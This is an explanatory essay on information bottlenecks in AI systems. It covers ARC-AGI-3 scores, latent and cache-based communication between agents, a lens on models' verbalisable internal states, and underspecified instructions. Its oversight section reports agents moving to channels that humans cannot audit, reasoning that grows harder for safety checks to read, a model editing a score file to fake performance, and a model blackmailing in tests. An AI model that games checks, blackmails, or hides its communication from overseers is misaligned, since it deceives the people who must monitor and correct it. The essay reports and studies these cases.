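*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI systems, describes a test of this kind of learning. The test consists of simple puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that a player must learn what everything does by trying it.

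The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system needs $a$, it scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system that needs 20 actions where a person needs 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't imply that a typical person can finish them all.

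When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra under the same standard conditions. The models' weights stayed fixed while they played, so anything they learned about a game came from their context.

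### Pictures written as numbers

The models in the official runs received each frame of the game as text, not as a picture. According to ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, a frame is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 15, each giving the colour of one cell. The models replied in text with the name of an action and, for a click, the coordinates of the cell. So a system learned unfamiliar environments by trial, with text as both its input and its output.

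This format loses no information. Each cell has one of 16 colours, which takes 4 bits, so a frame contains at most 16,384 bits, and the text specifies them all. The frame may still be harder to read as text. On a screen, a cell touches the one below it, but in the text of a full-sized grid, 63 other numbers separate them, and the cells of a vertical line are scattered through the whole passage.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. The foundation argues that models are not held back by difficulty perceiving the frames. It cites a version of one game on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with extra software from Duke University, using the same frames. But that software let the model run its own programs on the record of past frames, and a short program can find the shapes in a grid, so the model may have relied on programs for some of the perception. In another game, the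 model scored 0.0% with or without the software.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that models misread the frames and so waste their actions. When a model received the opening frames of two games as lists of coordinates, it scored 3 out of 28 for understanding them. When it received a picture and a short description of the shapes and how they relate, it scored 25. Two opening frames are a small sample, and a model that understands a frame may still play badly. Software had also picked out the shapes beforehand, so the picture alone can't explain the gain.

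Complete systems give mixed evidence on images. With *VISTA* (2026), a model that scored 40.68 under the official setup reached a perfect or near-perfect score on the 25 public games. VISTA supplies images, but it also keeps one continuous conversation and has the model write notes, so the gain can't be credited to images alone. According to ARC Prize, one competition team attributed its gains to combining pictures with text and to better underlying models. But the Strands Agents developers, who make a software kit for building agents, say that Opus 5 solved every level with their tools from the text grid alone. If the vendor's own claim is right, pictures are convenient in these games but not necessary.

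The rise in scores may also overstate how well models learn new environments in general. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 outscored its predecessor by a much smaller margin. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

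A high score also does little to address LeCun's concern with the physical world. The games are deterministic, nothing changes until the player moves, and the designers meant them to test reasoning more than perception. Writing out the small photograph of the mug in the same way would take 338,688 numbers, which still wouldn't include the mug's weight or the feel of its handle.

Memory mattered a great deal in the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old context. Its score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official score of 7.8%, so OpenAI's claim of tripling presumably uses a different baseline.

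Astra showed a similar effect. Under the standard conditions, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it developed a compact shorthand for them. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize also ran Astra with OpenAI's system for managing context, which preserves reasoning that the testers can't see. At the highest effort setting, this raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the best run at any setting reached 99.9%. In the highest-effort run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

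## What is lost when a model's internal state is put into words?

When a language model picks "mug" as the next word, the text doesn't show that the model gave "key" nearly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one choice can convey at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits. The hidden state behind it, with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. That is nearly 4,000 times as many, within the range of 1,000 to 10,000 that Liu gives for the compression.

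But the 65,536 bits measure storage space, and not all of that space holds useful information. Changing the last binary digit of one of the numbers in the hidden state will hardly ever change the text that follows. Tokens don't use their full capacity either, and carried only about 3.7 bits each on average in short stories.

How much a receiver loses by getting only the words depends on what it already has. A second copy of the model that has read the same text can recompute the whole hidden state, including the estimate for "key", so it loses only the time this takes. A different model can't do this because its weights are different. A model that has read none of the sender's text will also lack any facts the sender left out.

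### The way around the chosen token

Even within one model, later steps can use more than the chosen token. After the model picks "mug", its cache still holds the values it computed at "she reached for the red", and the model can use them through attention when it processes every later token. It computed those values before it chose, so they may reflect both the mug and the key.

This route is limited because attention in each layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier tokens. A result that first appears in layer 30 of a 36-layer model can reach only layers 31 to 36 at later tokens. The chosen token, by contrast, is fed into the first layer and passes through all 36.

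A model's fixed stack of layers can carry out only so many operations in sequence, however long the input is, so it helps the model to write down intermediate steps. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the prompt lists a long series of swaps. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, it can start each new step from the last result.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general version of this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, which covers the ball and cups. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of that length, the transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The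 proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

The position of the ball takes only 2.3 bits, so it fits easily into one token. Words work well for storing intermediate results of that size, but results with more structure are harder to write down.

### A round trip through a word problem

*The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando et al., 2026), a study from Apple, tested how well models can put nested structure into words. One model received an arithmetic expression, such as $A - (B \times (C + 4))$, and wrote a word problem that described it without mathematical symbols. Another model read only the word problem and tried to reconstruct the expression. Software then checked whether the two expressions were algebraically equivalent, so $B + A$ counted as a correct reconstruction of $A + B$.

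The researchers used 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations and tested every pairing of 16 models as writer and reader. Twelve were open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters; anyone can download and run them. The other four were commercial: GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Gemini models. A filter rejected word problems that contained mathematical notation, and each rejection counted as a failure. The researchers switched off the models' "thinking" modes, so a writer could not draft a problem and check it before answering.

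The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, recovered 92.9% of the expressions. Pairs of commercial models averaged 74.7%, and pairs of open-weight models only 9.4%. Accuracy also fell as expressions grew, from 88% with three operations to 71% with eight when a commercial model was the writer.

Writing and reading were partly separate skills. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, recovered 64.8% of the expressions from word problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. When the models swapped roles, Gemini recovered only 4.4% of the expressions from Gemma's problems.

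Suau and colleagues attributed a failure to the writer if none of the 16 readers could recover the expression from the word problem. By this test, 73.6% of failures arose in the writing. They call this figure a minimum because smaller panels of readers gave higher ones. But a better reader might recover some expressions that none of the 16 could, and those failures would then count as reading errors. The overall figure also reflects the many weak writers in the study. When a commercial model did the writing, the readers were at fault in 60 to 97% of failures.

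A shortage of bits can't explain the losses. An expression with eight operations has nine letters or numbers. It takes 2 bits to specify each operation, about 4 for each letter or number, and at most 10.5 for the way the operations nest, which comes to

$$8 \times 2 + 9 \times 4 + 10.5 \approx 62 \text{ bits}$$

At 1 bit per character, a word problem of a few hundred characters has ample room for that.

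The difficulty is conveying the nesting. "Twice A plus B" could mean $2A + B$ or $2(A + B)$, and English has no brackets to show which is meant. Expressions that nest to the right were harder than equally deep ones that nest to the left. A writer can describe $((A + B) \times C) - D$ as a series of steps that each change a running total. For $A - (B \times (C + D))$, the reader has to keep A and B in mind until the innermost sum is calculated. Word problems that used more arithmetical vocabulary were easier to decode.

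To estimate how much ordinary language loses, Suau and colleagues replaced the word problem with a formal notation that marks every grouping. Reader models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85 to 88% of the expressions from the notation, 18 to 20 percentage points more than from the best writer's prose. Models with under 4 billion parameters gained little from the notation, apparently because they couldn't read it fluently.

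The researchers then trained ten open-weight models on only about 3,600 examples, and all ten became better writers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training. On average, readers recovered between 51.9 and 59.5% of the expressions from the trained models' word problems, compared with 45.1% from Gemini's. However, the training examples used the same four operations and the same kinds of nesting as the test, so these results are close to the best that training could achieve. When the researchers instead trained the models on invented instructions for assembling coloured objects, nine of the ten improved as writers, but the best reached only 32.7%.

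So English can carry far more of this structure than most of the models put into it. A model writing with thinking switched on could also reread and correct its own word problem, but this study didn't test that.

### Passing the numbers instead

Latent reasoning avoids choosing a word at each step. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) describes an early version called Coconut. The model processes the prompt through its last layer, then uses the final hidden state as its next input in place of a token's embedding, without scoring the vocabulary to pick a token. That state passes through every layer, as a token would, and the model repeats this several times before it switches to words. It gets the benefit of extra steps without having to settle on "mug" while "key" is still possible. According to Xie and Alanwar, models that reason this way have outperformed models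 that reason in writing on several tasks.

Latent communication does something similar between models. CIPHER sends a weighted blend of embeddings, in which "mug" might have a weight of 0.5 and "key" a weight of 0.3. Other methods send hidden states.

A system called LatentMAS takes a third approach and sends the key-value cache. The sender reads its text and may take some latent steps, storing keys and values in every layer. Software then puts these in front of the receiver's own cache, layer by layer. When the receiver generates its answer, it attends to them as if they came from earlier text it had processed itself. For Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer open-weight model from Alibaba, the cache holds 73,728 numbers per token, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits each.

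This works directly only if sender and receiver are copies of the same model, because different models store their keys and values in different ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained an adapter to translate between them. It removes the sender's position codes from the keys and matches each of the receiver's layers to a sender layer at about the same relative depth. Small networks then convert the keys and values, and the adapter adds the receiver's own position codes. In training, the adapter first learns to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text, then to help the receiver produce good answers.

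Chen and colleagues tested the adapter on six pairings of Qwen3 models of different sizes. When both models had read the question, the adapter gave higher accuracy than text messages on all three tests that resembled its training data, and it required less computation.

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, improved accuracy without any training. The caches of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B have the same shape, so software can mix them number by number. On a science test, Qwen3-4B answered 78.0% of questions correctly alone, 83.8% with a one-sentence written hint from the larger Qwen3-8B, and 86.6% with a mixed cache. The mixed-cache score is slightly inflated, because Khare tried nine proportions and reported the best one for each test. When the smaller model was the sender, the written hint did better than the mixed cache on all four tests.

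The clearest benefit was speed. On another science test, the receiver began its answer 12 times sooner with the mixed cache than with the hint, because the sender didn't have to write anything. It finished only about 1.5 times sooner, because it still had to write the answer one token at a time.

None of these gains is close to a factor of a thousand, and we shouldn't expect accuracy to rise that much, since it can't exceed 100%. A better test of the capacity argument is to measure how much of the hidden message the receiver uses.

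### What the hidden message contributes

A hidden message can improve an answer without giving the receiver any information about the question, because any extra input may change how the receiver behaves, perhaps by making it work in a different style. Several studies from 2026 tested for this by replacing the message with one the sender had produced for a different question. If the receiver does just as well with the replacement, the gain can't have come from the content of the original message.

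Zhang and Emu did this with LatentMAS. On a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, hidden messages raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by 15 percentage points. Messages about other problems raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points depended on having the right message:

$$15.00 = 8.33 + 6.67$$

On school mathematics problems, the message lowered scores by only 1 point because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Having any message at all lowered scores by 6.17 points, while having the right one raised them by 5.17 points. The samples were small, and an 8-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern on the same problems.

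Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger audit that separated two situations. In one, the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. The sender read four sentences that paired made-up names with made-up words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the cache from those sentences, the main model was always correct. With a cache from four sentences that didn't contain the answer, it was correct 23 to 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

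In the other situation, both agents had the same question and the receiver could have solved it alone. In tests of Qwen3 models on school mathematics, science and medicine, giving the receiver the cache from the right question rather than from another question raised its score by less than 2.8 points. Cheng and colleagues chose that threshold because LatentMAS's developers had claimed a gain of about that size over text. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver had come to depend on having a cache of the usual kind, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from.

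This audit puts the upper limit on the value of the right message in school mathematics below Zhang and Emu's estimate of 5.17 points. Its result deserves more weight because it used 500 questions and five repeated runs, compared with their 100 questions and three runs, but the two audits also ran the system with different settings.

The result makes sense in terms of mutual information. Two copies of a model that read the same question can compute the same things from it, so a message from one gives the other little new information. The message matters a great deal when the sender has facts that the receiver lacks.

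Chen and colleagues found the same dependence on what the receiver knows when they blanked out parts of a cache. The sender and receiver were copies of a 4-billion-parameter model whose cache has 288 groups of keys and values. When the receiver could also read the question, it solved 88.3% of school mathematics problems with 10 of the groups, compared with 91.7% with all of them. Ten groups picked at random did about as well, so the receiver was probably relying on the question. Without the question, its accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. The sender could also have sent the question as text.

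In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) had agents send much smaller messages, each made up of four vectors of 128 numbers each, or 8,192 bits of storage. The agents were diffusion language models, which start with a passage of blanks and revise the whole passage in several rounds. They answered science questions with eight options, and each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer.

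The receiver answered correctly 72.6% of the time with no message and 80.8% of the time with messages from the same question. With messages from other questions, accuracy fell to 46.8%, so the messages clearly affected its answers. A single message sent just before the decision gave the highest accuracy, 87.8%, which suggests that the repeated early messages had interfered with the receiver's own processing.

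In these experiments, the receiver needed very little information. Specifying one option out of eight takes 3 bits, and one name out of four takes 2, so a single token could have carried either. Gazzaev and colleagues also trained their messages to preserve the label of the right answer, and they did not compare the messages with text. Such tests show that hidden messages can carry content, but they can't show any advantage from thousands of times more capacity.

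Better evidence for hidden messages comes from a system that doesn't work in words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a language model that received 32 vectors from a chess engine, along with the engine's output in words. As the researchers replaced more of the vectors with ones from other examples, performance fell steadily towards that of a version that received only the words. The vectors evidently contained information about the position that the words left out. Unlike a language model, which is trained almost entirely to produce text, a chess engine isn't trained to describe what it computes.

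### Text that only models can read

Models that communicate in tokens can also make their text denser. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress documents and didn't require the result to be readable to people. The models produced strings of abbreviations, symbols and emojis, mixed with words from several languages. The researchers call this text BabelTele and report that it kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

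The readability test used ten long passages with three multiple-choice questions each. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the compressed text than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

Each token of BabelTele is also much harder to predict. For one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the reported scores imply a mean code length of 2.9 bits per token for the original passages and 6.8 for the compressed ones. Some of the increase may be noise, because a surprising token isn't necessarily informative. But the comparison suggests that models can put more information into each token than ordinary prose does, without exchanging hidden states.

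How well a model understands BabelTele depends on which model wrote it. DeepSeek answered 94.4% of questions correctly from a set of original documents, 90.2% from versions compressed by GPT-5.4, and 69.6% from versions compressed by Moonshot AI's Kimi. Strong compression also tended to make the model reading the text write longer reasoning before it answered, which offset some of the saving from the shorter text.

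### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding which parts of a hidden state a model can report. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand varied prompts so that the pattern reflects a general readiness to say the word rather than its use in one sentence.

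They define the J-space as the part of a hidden state that a small number of these patterns can reproduce. It accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, says the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at a time.

To test whether the J-space determines what a model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

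They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside made up only 6 to 7% of the variation. Yet swapping that part alone brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest, scaled to the same strength.

The model also uses the J-space for reasoning it doesn't write out. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the model answered 6. When they removed the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to almost nothing.

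Other abilities bypass the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It was using knowledge of Spanish grammar in a form it couldn't report.

The concepts active in a model at any one point would fit in a short message. If there are 25 of them, picking them out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 330 bits, not counting how strongly each is active. Most of what the message leaves out seems to be automatic processing, which another language model would do for itself and a person would rarely ask about.

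The percentages are rough because variation in activity doesn't measure information in bits, and a pattern that accounts for little of the variation may still be important. The lens also recognises only concepts whose names are a single token, so the share that a model can report may be larger than it appears. The main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### When people can no longer read the exchange

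Xie and Alanwar mention a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents began a conversation in English. After each confirmed that the other was an AI system, they switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Xie and Alanwar consider the switch reasonable because a machine doesn't need a code designed for human ears. They would have a model use language to communicate with people and some other form for its internal work. They say people could then no longer audit what happens inside the model.

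When agents exchange written messages, the text serves as a log, so a developer who gets a wrong answer can read back to find the message where the error occurred. A cache passed between agents leaves no such log, and as Cheng and colleagues point out, it requires the sender and receiver to use compatible versions of a model. Gazzaev and colleagues warn that hidden messages aren't private, since the vectors may encode sensitive information that nobody can see. Liu finds that the field has settled on using words for anything people need to oversee and hidden states for other messages between agents.

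That division assumes people never need to oversee what passes in between. Many safety checks involve reading a model's intermediate reasoning for signs of deception or a harmful plan. This can become harder even when the reasoning remains in text. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less readable for safety checks.

A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of its internal state. In one of Anthropic's pre-release audits, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the word "manipulation" was active in its J-space. In another test, designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmailing an executive, the words "fake" and "fictional" were active in the model's J-space before it had written anything. The model never attempted blackmail under normal conditions,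 but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the patterns for those words.

The Jacobian lens may therefore restore some of the oversight that people lose when models stop using words. But it needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of commercial systems don't have. It also lists single words without connecting them, so a reader who sees "leverage" and "threat" still has to work out who is threatening whom.

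## How much can a person tell a system?

A café owner asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to software, to plan next week's shifts. She doesn't mention that a new oven arrives on Tuesday morning or that two of her staff have fallen out. Nor does she mention who works well together in a rush, which she knows by feel but couldn't explain.

Her feel for a good team is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. In 1966 he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." By contrast, she could type out the facts about the oven or the quarrel in a few seconds. These facts are examples of what the economist Friedrich Hayek, in a 1945 essay that Thinking Machines quotes, called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place." But she knows thousands of such facts about her café,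 and she has to realise which ones the agent needs.

### What people leave out

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of real requests. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. They selected conversations in which the researcher reworded the question after seeing an answer, then compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information that the first lacked. The added information included the scope of the question, such as a period or a population, in 45% of those 176 cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as what to compare, in 33%.

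The 203 cases don't show how often first questions fall short, because the sample leaves out conversations in which the first answer was good enough. Some of the additions may also have come from the agent. A researcher who asks about "pain relievers" may learn the term "non-aspirin NSAIDs" from the first report and use it in her next question, in which case she could not have included it in her first.

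Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from existing test questions and gave them to three agents, one built on GPT-5.4. The answers met fewer of the original requirements, especially when the scope or technical terms were missing. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a user could get a well-sourced report on a slightly different question and have no obvious reason to doubt it. The agents mostly gave no sign of noticing that details were missing. Their searches used fewer words from the question and more that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found, which suggests that they filled in the missing details from their training.

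Filling gaps this way often works. The café owner doesn't need to say that nobody should work for twenty hours straight. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Stating every requirement didn't reliably help either, because the models couldn't follow them all and some conflicted.

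### Guessing or asking

A person who received the café owner's request would probably ask a question or two. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models also ask for clarification, using 1,000 questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When Su and Cardie asked ten models whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

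The models' awareness was weaker than it looks, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. The models were also old by 2026, and the strongest included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More recent agents ask more often, at least during long tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's data show that its coding agent stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

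*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 practical computer tasks. It made the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task asked for the number of lines in a file, and the version without a goal only identified the file. The test ran five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its commands. It made three attempts at every combination, for a total of 20,160 runs.

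Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the fully specified task. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered |
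|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Users notice when an agent hasn't been given a goal, because it usually fails to finish the task. But an agent that hasn't been given the constraints finishes as often as ever, so the user may not find out that it opened a confidential file. The zero is partly a result of the study's design, since the scoring applied rules that the agents had never seen and the tasks offered tools whose use broke those rules. A new employee might also open a file if nobody had said it was off limits.

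The last column suggests that the agents rarely asked about constraints. With full instructions they succeeded 76.5% of the time, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in about 4% of runs, assuming they asked equally often on easy and hard tasks. The same calculation gives roughly 30% when the goal was missing. The difference makes sense, because an agent has nothing to do without a goal but can carry out a task without noticing that a prohibition is missing.

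How often a system asks questions also depends on the harness, not only on the model's ability to recognise missing information. Systems using the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% for the other three harnesses.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks and had a second language model, which played the user and knew what was missing, answer agents' questions. On one set of tasks requiring software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the incomplete tasks when it couldn't ask questions, and on 78% when it could. It scored 100% with full instructions, but only because Pu and colleagues had selected tasks that it and two other models could complete. They had also selected half the incomplete versions because agents consistently failed them, so the drop to 47% is larger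 than one would expect from everyday omissions.

Some models asked questions much more often than others. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts on these tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any on a set of programming tasks. The number of questions also depended on how the user was described to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It gained 25.6 points on a measure of partial progress with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive.

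Answers to an agent's questions don't always make up for details missing from a request. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues shortened 500 bug reports and required coding agents to question a simulated user before fixing the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89% as well as it had with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 only 54%. The simulated user replied at once from a complete description. The café owner has no such description, and she may not be able to tell an agent what makes a good team.

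### Telling by choosing

If she sees two plans for a busy Saturday, she may still know at once which is better. A choice between two options conveys at most 1 bit, so ten such choices can single out one plan from at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

Choosing between two letters is slow when she has words for what she wants. Reading two 300-word letters takes her about two and a half minutes, and her choice gives the system 1 bit. Typing "too formal, and cut the second paragraph" takes about four seconds and conveys about 40 bits. Choosing is worth the time mainly when she can recognise the difference but not describe it.

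Developers also train models on judgements of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may depend on people's choices between answers or on a program that checks whether an answer is right. By Shannon's entropy formula, a pass-or-fail reward carries 1 bit if the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits if it passes nine times in ten, and 0.08 bits if it passes one time in 100. A written demonstration can convey far more. At the 3.7 bits per token measured for short stories, a 500-token solution carries about 1,850 bits, though a model that would have written much the same solution learns little from it.

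Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested whether so little information needs only a small change to the model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. At the smallest setting, rank 1, $B$ is a single column of numbers and $A$ a single row. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

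In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the rewards held at most

$$10{,}000 \times 32 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

or 40 kilobytes. They probably held less, because the method compares each attempt with the average for the same problem and learns nothing when all 32 pass or all 32 fail. The rank-1 addition had about 3 million numbers, ample room for 320,000 bits, and it did as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, where the model learns from every token of a written example, small additions fell behind after enough data. This contrast fits the idea that rewards carry much less information than text, although a change can also be simple for other reasons.

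Larger training runs use little feedback too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or under a megabyte. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that ordinary training text supplies about 3 bits per token. Ten trillion tokens would supply nearly six million times as much information as R1-Zero's rewards.

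*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the puzzle that reinforcement learning works even though a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and get a single number in return. Some people conclude that this training can only bring out behaviour the model already had.

A calculation shows why that can be enough. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in 16, when it happens to check its work. To make it always behave as it does in those successful attempts, training has to supply

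$$\log_2 16 = 4 \text{ bits}$$

of selection, in the sense that it keeps one-sixteenth of what the model might have written and discards the rest. The solution itself may run to thousands of tokens, but the model already knows how to write it. If checking helps with many kinds of problem, the same few bits improve them all.

Suppose the model would succeed once in a trillion attempts. Selecting that behaviour would take only about 40 bits, but the model would need around a trillion attempts to earn its first reward. The failures before then are expected, so they convey almost no information, and a single demonstration would help far more.

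The sceptics' conclusion is still too strong if training can proceed in stages. A model that learns to check its work may then succeed at harder problems and learn from those successes. Ten rounds that each select one behaviour in 16 add up to 40 bits, provided something rewards the intermediate steps. The same limits apply to the café owner. By choosing between plans, she can steer a system towards one it is able to produce, but she can't tell it about the oven this way unless one of the plans happens to leave Tuesday morning free.

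### Listening while talking

In a turn-based chat, the system reacts only after the owner finishes her request, and she usually reacts only after it finishes its answer. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes a "clarification spiral" in which coding agents start work at once on mistaken assumptions. In speech, people catch many such mistakes early because the speaker can move on when the listener nods and explain when the listener frowns.

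These signals help build common ground, the knowledge that both people know they share. Thinking Machines cites work by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who found that people communicate better when they can see the same things, hear each other's words as they are spoken, and send and receive at the same time. A frown may convey only one bit of information, but its timing can make it useful. A 500-word answer takes over three minutes to speak at 160 words a minute, and a frown after the first sentence could save most of that time.

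Most commercial voice systems use separate software to detect when the user has stopped speaking, and only then pass the words to the model. A user can interrupt, but the model can't start speaking on its own when something changes on camera. Thinking Machines gives the example of someone who asks a system to count their push-ups. The system says "Sure thing!" and then stays silent because there is no further sound to trigger a response.

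In May 2026, the company announced an alternative that it calls an interaction model. The model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video and text and generating 200 milliseconds of output. At normal speaking speed, each slice covers about half a word. All the slices go into one sequence, so the model can learn from the order of events when to speak, when to stay silent and when to talk over someone. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*, earlier systems such as Moshi worked similarly but were smaller and built for speed.

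Because reacting this quickly leaves little time to think, the interaction model sends harder work, along with the whole conversation so far, to a second model in the background. It keeps talking with the user and brings in the results when they arrive.

The table shows some of the company's own results for the first version, TML-Interaction-Small, beside the best rival score it reported.

| Test | TML-Interaction-Small | Best rival |
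|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying, in seconds (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.57 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| FD-bench v1.5: interruptions and background speech | 77.8 | 54.3 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live) |
| QIVD: spoken questions about live video | 54.0 | 59.0 (Qwen 3.5 Omni) |
| Audio MultiChallenge: intelligence and following instructions in speech | 43.4 | 48.5 (GPT-Realtime-2) |
| IFEval: following written instructions | 89.7 | 95.2 (GPT-Realtime-2) |

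The two scores for GPT-Realtime-2 come from its strongest reasoning mode, which took 1.63 seconds to reply, four times as long. On a test of spoken reasoning, TML-Interaction-Small scored 75.7 alone and 96.5 with the background model, while the best rivals scored 96.6. Thinking Machines also devised or adapted tests of skills it designed its model to have, such as counting repetitions in a video, and says no existing model does anything meaningful on them.

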